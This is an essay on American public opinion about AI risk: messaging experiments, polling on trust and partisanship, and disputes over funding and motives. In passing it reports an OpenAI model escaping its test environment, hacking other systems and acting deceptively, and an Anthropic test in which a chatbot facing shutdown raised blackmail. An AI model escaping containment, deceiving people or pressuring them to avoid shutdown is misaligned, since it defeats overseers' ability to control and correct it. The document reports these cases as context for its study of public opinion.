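A message about AI risk may be more persuasive if it mentions extinction at the end rather than the beginning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the American research firm held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a message, so researchers can see which passages they like. Engagious tested scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

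The script that worked with all four groups had this order:

1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children.
2. An AI model already behaving dangerously.
3. Future catastrophes, including AI that threatens humanity by itself.
4. Specific rules, such as federal testing, reports of serious incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis.

In July the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Industry leaders may be poor messengers in general. Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026) reports four studies with about 55,000 people. In these studies, scientists and ordinary citizens were better than government and industry leaders at moving Americans to act on environmental, health and technology crises.

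For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively, which the firm calls the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect because future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering.

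The incident may not fully explain the August script's success. In that script, Engagious also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a weak claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing. The firm gives no sample sizes, and focus groups are usually small. It measured only reactions to a script, so we don't know whether participants later acted. Participants also rejected an optimistic script promising better health, more food and patient AI tutors, though a script written by optimists might have done better.

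The July groups supported the six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general. A campaign for these rules alone may not need to mention extinction, but a campaign to ban superintelligence has to explain what the ban would prevent.

### The case for leading with extinction

People who put extinction first in their messages do so because they think it is the main danger. In their view, someone who believes AI may kill everyone but talks to the public about electricity bills is hiding her real motive. Nate Soares argued in a 2025 essay that listeners take the danger more seriously when speakers state it plainly and without embarrassment. *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) expresses respect for this honesty, but argues that speakers can choose among several true ways of saying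 something and should consider their audience.

A campaign's message may also affect which laws it wins. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over suicides linked to chatbots will lead to safety testing, independent audits and company liability, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that lawmakers might stop at age limits or symbolic bans. Those measures would do little to prevent loss of control over AI.

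ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Even the founder who wants campaigners to stop leading with extinction cites this as a success for catastrophic warnings. Witte's model may explain this, because frightened members of parliament, unlike the public, can introduce a bill or vote for one. However, the campaign had no comparison group of parliamentarians who heard about other harms, and making a public statement is much less politically risky than voting against a powerful industry.

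Campaigns also depend on a few people who do most of the work, and average responses can obscure their contribution. Suppose one message persuades 20% of 1,000 people to spend two minutes signing a petition, while another persuades only 1% to volunteer for 50 hours a year. The petition produces about 7 hours of effort, and the volunteers produce 500. A trial with 430 people in each group would probably not detect the second message's effect, since only about four people would volunteer. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that members of the AI safety community are unusual in being able to act after facing messages about death. They take this as a reason not to rely on such messages with the public, but it also means that the messages can recruit people who respond as that community does.

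It is hard to judge from one protest how large that base has become. According to the forum post, around 300 people attended a London march in February 2026, but a participant writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) described thousands. Several groups organized the march, and the participant's account does not mention extinction, so even an exact count would not measure the appeal of extinction warnings.

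Extinction warnings can make people more concerned. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Those answers probably overstate the change, because people who have just read a warning can guess what its writer hopes to hear.

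Some groups that focus on catastrophe have started to give people more to do. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) argues that most people already want AI developed more carefully but don't consider the issue important enough. Wiblin, who works at the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, pairs the warning with seven projects that ordinary people can help with. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that AI safety could learn from the variety of tactics in the climate movement, which also deals with "things which are too terrifying to contemplate".

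### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and within days two other people shot at his door. Nobody was hurt. According to jasmi.news, the 20-year-old who threw the Molotov cocktail had joined a Discord chat group associated with Pause AI, which campaigns against extinction risk. He had also published a post on existential risk that called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths".

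The post shows that he feared extinction and despised the people building AI, but not that either belief made him attack. The jasmi.news writer, writing within days, said the attackers' exact motives were unknown. Little was known about the other two beyond their ages, 23 and 25. Most prominent people in AI safety, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attacks.

Not all of the violence that spring came from people associated with fear of extinction. The week before, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

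## How do the opposed narratives affect trust?

After the Molotov attack on Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Optimists and safety advocates often answer a claim about AI by attacking the motives of whoever made it. If listeners believe both sets of accusations, they may stop trusting anyone on the subject. Americans distrust most of the people involved, but it is much less clear that the two camps' argument is the reason.

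### Whom Americans trust on AI

Most Americans have limited trust in AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults in March, and only 21% said they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 76% said some of the time or hardly ever. Those answers had barely changed since April 2025, although the share who used AI to research a topic had risen from 37% to 51%. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% had little or no trust in AI.

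These questions are mostly about whether AI gives correct answers, while the doom narrative is about whether people could control a far more capable system. Someone whose chatbot keeps making mistakes may trust it less and also find an AI takeover harder to believe.

Americans are just as wary of the people who run the companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's second release titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September, 74% of 1,202 adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 24% had some or a lot. The release came out a day after President Trump announced that the industry would police its own safety, with outside assessments of its models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses in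 general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

People trust scientists much more. In October 2024, 76% of 9,593 adults told Pew that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. That figure covers all scientists, however, and many leading AI researchers work for the companies people distrust. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans in 2018 whom they trusted to develop AI, university researchers ranked near the top, but only half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in them.

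Trust in the government as a regulator depends heavily on who runs it. In February 2026, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026*, 67% of 5,119 adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Democrats and Republicans had moved in opposite directions after Trump returned to office. AP-NORC (2026) found an even larger reversal in trust in federal information on any subject:

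| | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| At least moderate trust in information from federal agencies | 72% | 41% | 26% | 49% |

The AI debate can hardly be the main cause of a reversal that extends to every subject. The wording of survey questions matters too, since some people presumably think well of their country but badly of its government. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 44% of 3,605 adults trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI in March 2025 and 47% did not. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union with the job (54%) than the United States (36%).

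Trust in AI companies and regulation has mostly held steady since 2023 as the quarrel between optimists and pessimists has grown louder, which is evidence against the quarrel destroying trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of Americans lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly in 2026, the same share as in 2024, though Democrats had become warier and Republicans less so. Fox News polls cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI at 39% in 2023 and 36% in 2026. Gallup's measure of trust in businesses was still slightly higher in 2026 than in 2023. Favorable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% between September and early October 2026, a period of unusually loud warnings, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve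 of Trump’s Handling* (2026), though a rise of that size could be noise.

Trust might have risen without the quarrel, as more people used AI and got used to it. Distrust may also have come first and shaped which narrative people accepted. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, wealthier people were both more optimistic about AI and more trusting of existing institutions. The claim that the two narratives have lowered trust is a conjecture, and the best reasons to take it seriously come from how accusations, disagreement and failed forecasts affect listeners.

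### The accusations and the replies

Critics of the doom narrative often call it marketing, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Defenders reply that some of the warnings come from people with nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. In September 2026 a researcher quit Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Around the same time, Dario Amodei called on the leading American companies to slow down together. Companies rarely promote their products by asking to delay them, although a joint slowdown would also benefit a company that was already ahead.

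More of the public sides with the defenders. Politico's pollster, Public First, surveyed 2,064 adults online that month, just after the resignation and Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were meant to make products seem more powerful.

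Others suspect that companies warn of catastrophe to get rules that only large firms can afford, which economists call regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but a weaker one to the suspicion that safety rules would burden its big rivals more, since Anthropic already did much of what the law required.

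Two of Anthropic's early investors add to the suspicion. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, are also among the largest donors to AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized OpenAI's safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates do not raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he also saw a real risk that many advocates were "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

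Sacks has also blamed what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative view of AI. A few donors did pay for much of the movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied technology coverage for two decades, argues this at length in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She names Moskovitz, Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried as the main funders of hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk. She wants reporters who quote a warning to ask who is giving it, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

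The second half of Sacks's claim, that this network turned consumers against AI, is much harder to defend. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed near 50% through 2025. Safety groups began paying video creators in earnest only around 2025, so those campaigns can't explain the jump. The open letters of 2023 might have contributed, but ChatGPT reached the public at the same time. Consumers also seem to dislike AI mostly for reasons other than extinction risk, which they ranked below job losses and damage to relationships in the Seismic Foundation's research.

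Optimists are also accused of making forecasts as a sales pitch. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so it profits if people expect abundance and lawmakers stay out of the way. Weiss-Blatt concedes that the utopian story is overpromised, but she directs her three questions at the people who warn about AI, because in her view optimists "build" while doomsayers try to stop them. That is a poor reason to question only one side, since anyone deciding whether to believe a forecast of cures and higher wages has the same reason to ask who pays the forecaster. An optimist could fairly answer that investors put money into things they already believe in. The same answer works for Tallinn, since fearing extinction would be a reason to fund people trying to prevent it.

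So a financial interest doesn't show that a claim is false. It can still reasonably change how much a listener learns from it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger from AI is serious, and believes an honest expert would warn of it 90% of the time if it were serious and 10% of the time if it weren't. After hearing one warning, she should raise her estimate to 69%:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

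Now suppose she comes to believe that half of the people who give such warnings would give them regardless of the facts. The chance of hearing a warning becomes 95% if the danger is serious and 55% if it isn't, so the same warning raises her estimate only to 30%. The accusation has made the warning less informative without refuting the expert, and an accusation against optimists would do the same to their reassurances. These figures are invented, but they show how a listener who believes both camps' accusations could become hard to persuade, even with good evidence.

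### Paid creators and political money

Safety groups have paid for some of the recent warnings on social media. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since starting a digital media program on AI safety, which planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it pays established creators because they reach more people. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60% of their output concerned AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

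Creators don't necessarily agree with their sponsors. ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, the science channel run by Hank Green, who said he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us" and that he also interviews critics of AI hype. Other creators choose their words to attract more viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. A viewer who later reads the paper may feel misled, even though the detail is in it. Newspapers face the same temptation. Weiss-Blatt quotes a Guardian journalist who said an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on the best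 cases.

Much of the money on the other side goes into elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The network started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, over 80 times the annual cost of the Future of Life Institute's video program. Meta has also funded super PACs, and Sacks has launched his own.

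The comparison is too favorable to the safety movement, however, because its donors had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on research groups and on persuading elite institutions. The Future of Life Institute's $600 million came from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. The industry is also divided. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor regulating AI.

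Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thinks the money has polarized the field. She says policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or resist, while civil rights get less attention than they need. She bases this view on her experience in policy work and offers no measurements.

Research on advertising gives some idea of how sponsorship affects audiences. Martin Eisend and colleagues combined dozens of studies in 2020 and found that when creators disclosed that a company had paid for their content, people recognized it as advertising more often and found it less credible. Most of those studies concerned consumer products, and viewers might be more forgiving of a charity that pays for a warning, or less forgiving if they had thought the creator was speaking freely.

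### Executives, scientists and advocates

Industry leaders were poor messengers in the Boston College studies and in Engagious's focus groups with conservatives. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, however, whether the source was a scientist or the news made almost no difference.

Two polls taken less than two weeks apart found that about half of Americans think AI leaders sincerely believe their warnings of extinction, and about three-quarters don't trust those leaders. If both polls describe the public accurately, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust AI leaders but think their extinction warnings are sincere (50 + 74 − 100 = 24).

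An AI executive who warns of extinction while building more powerful models may both gain and lose credibility. In 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for giving courts more power, because he had nothing to gain from it. An executive who says the company's product could kill everyone also seems to be arguing against self-interest. But people notice when advisers ignore their own advice. In 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found that participants rated a climate researcher as less credible when told that the researcher's personal energy use was high. It is unclear which effect is stronger among the public.

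Independent scientists have a different worry, that calling for action will make them look like activists. The best evidence again concerns climate change. In a study published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a post by a fictional climate scientist. Some versions only described a finding, while others urged various kinds of action. The scientist lost credibility only in the version that called for building more nuclear power plants. By analogy, Hinton or Yoshua Bengio can probably say that governments should reduce the risk from AI without losing much trust, but would risk more by backing a particular unpopular measure. That inference goes beyond the evidence, because the fictional scientist was a stranger whom nobody had accused of anything.

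In November 2009, hackers released emails from a British research center, and critics said they showed climate scientists manipulating data. Several official inquiries found no fraud. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues later linked the episode to a fall in Americans' trust in climate scientists, mainly among people who were politically conservative or strongly individualistic. If accusations against AI researchers work similarly, they will reduce trust most among people already inclined to believe them, and could leave average trust almost unchanged.

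### Disagreement and uncertainty

People who can't judge the argument between Hinton and LeCun over extinction have to explain why two leaders of the same field disagree. In a 2017 paper, Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues studied how people explain such disagreements, using 56 disputed forecasts on seven subjects. Less educated people tended to conclude that the experts were incompetent. People who felt they knew the subject well tended to suspect financial or ideological bias. The most educated were more likely to blame the complexity of the world, which is probably the fairest explanation of the dispute over extinction.

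The accusations of motive may therefore work best on people who follow AI closely enough to feel informed, since they already tend to attribute disagreement to bias. This is another conjecture, because Dieckmann's team did not study the AI debate.

The public seems to respond differently to experts who are uncertain than to experts who contradict one another. In 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed 48 experiments on uncertainty in science communication. Open disagreement among scientists tended to affect audiences badly, while giving a range of error had good effects or none. The same year, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people. Adding a numerical range to a figure such as the unemployment rate lowered trust only slightly, but a vague statement that the figure was uncertain lowered it more.

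Climate research suggests that scientists can admit too much uncertainty. Lauren Howe and colleagues showed scientists' predictions about sea level rise to Americans, who accepted them more readily when they came with a best and worst case. The gain disappeared when the scientists added that storms made it impossible to know the full extent of the damage.

Forecasts about extinction from AI look more like that last case. Answers in Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers ranged from almost zero to near certainty, and there is no record of past extinctions to check them against. Giving the range is honest, but the studies of unemployment figures and sea levels can't show whether it earns trust on a question where the experts openly disagree.

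### Predictions with dates

In 2016 Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still needed radiologists a decade later, and Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Forecasts that overstate how quickly AI will improve can embarrass both optimists and pessimists, because both expect it to become very powerful.

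Weather forecasting provides evidence on the effects of false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in places with higher false alarm rates, presumably because residents had learned to ignore the sirens. In a 2015 laboratory study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. Frequent false alarms made them somewhat less likely to follow the advice, but giving them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing the number of false alarms did. For AI, the equivalent would be saying "a one in five chance by 2030" instead of "by 2030".

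People can learn how reliable tornado warnings are because each season brings many of them, but a warning of extinction can come true only once. Each safe year looks like a small failure for people who predicted an early date and is only weak evidence against people who predicted a late one. Weiss-Blatt accuses doomsayers of constantly moving the goalposts. Some surely do, but good forecasters also revise their dates when they get new evidence, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell the two apart.

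## Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Republicans and Democrats worry about AI to a similar degree. They disagree more about who should regulate it, and they disagree most when a poll question names a president. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but that total doesn't show how far apart the parties are.

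### Similar worries

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2023, about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to figures in Anderson and Bishop. By June 2025 the two parties were equally worried, because Republicans had grown less worried and Democrats more so. If these trends continue, Democrats may become the more worried party.

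Democrats may already have overtaken Republicans in pessimism about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 American adults, conducted between February 17 and March 20, 2026, in which 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years and 17% expected a positive one. The full results, in the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), show that 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans expected a negative impact. Pew asked a different question, so the two surveys don't prove that a partisan gap opened in the months between them.

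The gap between Democrats and Republicans stays small when pollsters ask people to choose between safety and innovation. In May 2026, Fox News worked with a Democratic and a Republican polling firm to survey 1,002 registered voters. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026), 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought AI regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. The age gap was larger, with 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those 65 and over giving that answer. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety first.

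Other polls have also found bipartisan support for regulating AI. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported it for regulation in general, and *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers. But bipartisan agreement is common in American polling. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) found it on more than a dozen issues that Congress had failed to resolve, including health care costs and Social Security.

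### Judging the people in charge

The partisan gap grows as questions move from AI itself to the people who control it:

| Question | Source and date of survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Protecting the public matters more than innovation | Balara, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
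| Safety is the higher priority | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 36% | 54% | 18 points |
| Trust the European Union to do so | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 54% | About 33% | 21 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
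| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 points |
| Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 points |

The pollsters asked different people different questions over 18 months, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the order makes sense. A Democrat and a Republican who both want companies to test their models before release will both choose safety over innovation. But if a pollster asks them whether the government has done enough, both are judging Trump's administration, and they may give opposite answers even though they agree about testing. Opposite answers are more likely if the poll names Trump.

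The responses to the Annenberg question about government are therefore less reassuring than the center's summary, which stresses that majorities of both parties said "too little". The 24-point gap between the parties is large, and the Republican majority is uncertain. The 53% figure comes from 519 people and has a margin of error of nearly 6 points after allowing for the survey's weighting. Another 39% of Republicans thought the amount of regulation was about right, compared with 14% of Democrats.

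Annenberg's researchers also point out that the 65-point gap on Harris and Trump was the smallest among the eight issues they tested, though the gap on prescription drug prices was 66 points. A better sign that AI is less partisan is that more people saw no difference between the two politicians. On AI regulation, 24% thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with 19% on drug prices and 7% to 13% on the other six issues.

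Republicans seem unsure what to make of Trump's AI policy. In the September poll, 77% of them approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure. Some 42% thought he put innovation first, while 28% thought he put safety first.

Some of the disagreement is about AI policy rather than politicians. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether the country should slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep a lead over China.

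The expectancy-value model shows how people can share a fear and still disagree about what to do. Suppose two voters both rate a law that slows AI at +4 on safety and −4 on competition with China. A voter who gives safety 60% of the weight and competition the rest has an attitude of 4 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = +0.8, while one who gives safety 40% has an attitude of −0.8. If the second voter already accepts the danger, telling him more about it won't change his mind. He would need to hear that the law wouldn't help China, or that other countries would slow down too.

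### Companies and parties

Partisan gaps have also opened over particular companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the most visible companies in America. In 2024 OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 the difference was 12 points, Axios reported. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened. These are points on a reputation score, so they aren't comparable with the percentages in other polls.

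Anthropic was the exception, with a partisan gap of only 1 point. It ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. The two companies sell similar products, so opinions of AI in general can't explain the difference between them. Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration earlier that year, over safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, may have kept it from gaining the Republican goodwill that other AI companies gained. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI reassured some of his supporters. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

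Neither party clearly leads on AI. On September 15, Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. The difference was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans were ahead. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage.

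Public opinion probably didn't reverse in a week. Voters may have little idea what either party would do, which would make their answers depend more on a poll's wording and sample. Rothschild describes Trump as favoring rapid expansion, other Republicans as more cautious, and Democrats as lacking a common plan. The near-tie also hid a large age gap. Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those aged 18 to 29.

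### Beliefs about winners and losers

Economic beliefs could divide voters even if politicians said little about AI. For "Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI", published in Public Opinion Quarterly, Borwein et al. asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whom they expected AI to help and harm. According to a Caltech blog post by one of the researchers, the YouGov survey took place in November 2023. The questions included whether AI would replace workers or make them more productive, and what it would do to wages, hiring and prices.

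The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding unobserved ("latent") groups of people who tend to give the same combinations of answers. Under the method's assumptions, each group has its own probability of giving each answer, and within a group one answer doesn't help to predict another. A computer starts with guesses about the groups, estimates how likely each person is to belong to each one, updates the groups' answer probabilities, and repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

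A made-up example with two groups and three questions shows how the method places one person:

| | Threatened group | Hopeful group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public | 40% | 60% |
| Expects AI to replace workers | 90% | 30% |
| Expects AI to lower wages | 80% | 20% |
| Expects AI to harm consumers | 70% | 20% |

Suppose someone expects AI to replace workers and lower wages but not to harm consumers. The probability that a random person is in the threatened group and gives these answers is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.0864. For the hopeful group, it is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0288. So the probability that this person is in the threatened group is 0.0864 ÷ (0.0864 + 0.0288), or 75%. A simple average of the three answers would show only that the person is fairly pessimistic.

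Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that Borwein and her colleagues sorted people into four groups. The most supportive group expected AI to assist workers and bring consumers lower prices and better products, but a significant share of the public saw it as a threat that would replace workers and harm consumers. People who felt threatened preferred policies that delay job losses, such as restrictions on businesses, while optimists preferred helping workers adapt, such as through retraining.

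The groups were also associated with party preferences. This is more informative than if the researchers had sorted people by party, because they formed the groups using only beliefs about the economy. But the number of groups is partly a matter of judgment, and with 6,056 people even a small difference between parties can be statistically significant. The questions were about jobs and prices, so the study can't show whether the doom narrative divides the parties.

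Dolan adds that voters tend to adopt their leaders' view of new technologies. A single survey can't establish that, because people might equally choose a party that already shares their economic views. The researchers themselves conclude that the divisions exist and that politicians could easily exploit them.

The date of the survey also matters. In 2023 Joe Biden was president and Pew was finding more concern among Republicans than Democrats. If beliefs about winners and losers were the main cause of the partisan gap, it would be odd for Republicans to become less concerned as AI became more capable. Their change fits Trump's return to office better, but most of the rise in Democrats' concern came before he returned. It went from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, and rose only another 5 points by 2025. The two parties probably changed for different reasons.

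### Canada and Britain

Borwein and her colleagues found partisan divisions in a sample that included Canadians, so these divisions aren't only a product of Trump. A separate Canadian study, *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, used latent class analysis to compare 1,100 local politicians with 5,510 of their constituents. The two groups differed systematically in what they expected AI to do to firms, consumers and workers, and these differences went with different policy preferences. Most Canadian municipal politicians run without a party label, so party loyalty can't easily explain the gap.

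British adults are about as worried as Americans. In the *UK Compass* survey, 69% were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited, and more than half of the concerned group felt "much more" concerned than excited. These totals don't show how the parties compare, but left- and right-leaning participants chose similar proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, which included Britain. Conservative Rishi Sunak's 2023 summit and ControlAI's cross-party campaign suggest that warnings about catastrophe also have supporters on both sides of British politics.

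Party cues on AI may be weaker in Britain, but that could change quickly if one party made AI a campaign issue.

### Trump voters and Trump's policy

In the United States, the clearest disagreement within a party is among Republicans, over whether federal law should preempt (override or block) state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the original version of Trump's spending and tax bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 44% of Trump voters opposed the moratorium, 23% supported it and a third weren't sure. Harris voters opposed it by 65% to 14%.

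In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them. Many of his voters didn't share his position, although Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the order made clear where each party's supporters stood. Politico's *Poll* (2026), a May article on how job losses and China divided Republicans, quotes Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, as saying that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome here". The Daily Herald had earlier quoted a critic from the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants guardrails, arguing that "MAGA is not for this".

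The most detailed evidence comes from Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against preemption, and drew extra participants from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. They first showed people statements about AI without naming who had made them:

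| Statement | Speaker | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | Pope Leo XIV | 60% |
| AI works against "the working man" | Josh Hawley, Republican senator | 44% |
| AI will bring enormous gains through faster science | Sam Altman | 38% |
| Government should cut red tape so American companies win | David Sacks | 35% |
| Developing AI is a moral obligation | Marc Andreessen | 32% |

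Almost as many people disagreed with Andreessen (31%) as agreed. Only 18% disagreed with Altman's version of the optimist narrative, perhaps because it promised scientific progress without telling anyone they had an obligation. These figures cover all voters, but they illustrate the choice facing Republicans, who can hear both Hawley's message and Sacks's from within their own party.

Toscano and Stone then ran an experiment in which they told each participant about a candidate for Congress with a randomly chosen party and position on AI. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harming children, limiting states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Participants said whether this information made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

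Trump and Harris voters both favored candidates who supported liability. Republican voters' views on federal preemption of state laws depended on where they lived. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, they strongly opposed Republican candidates who supported preemption, but in the states where he did worst, they favored such candidates. This may be because preemption would override the laws of Republican-run states in the first group and Democratic-run states in the second.

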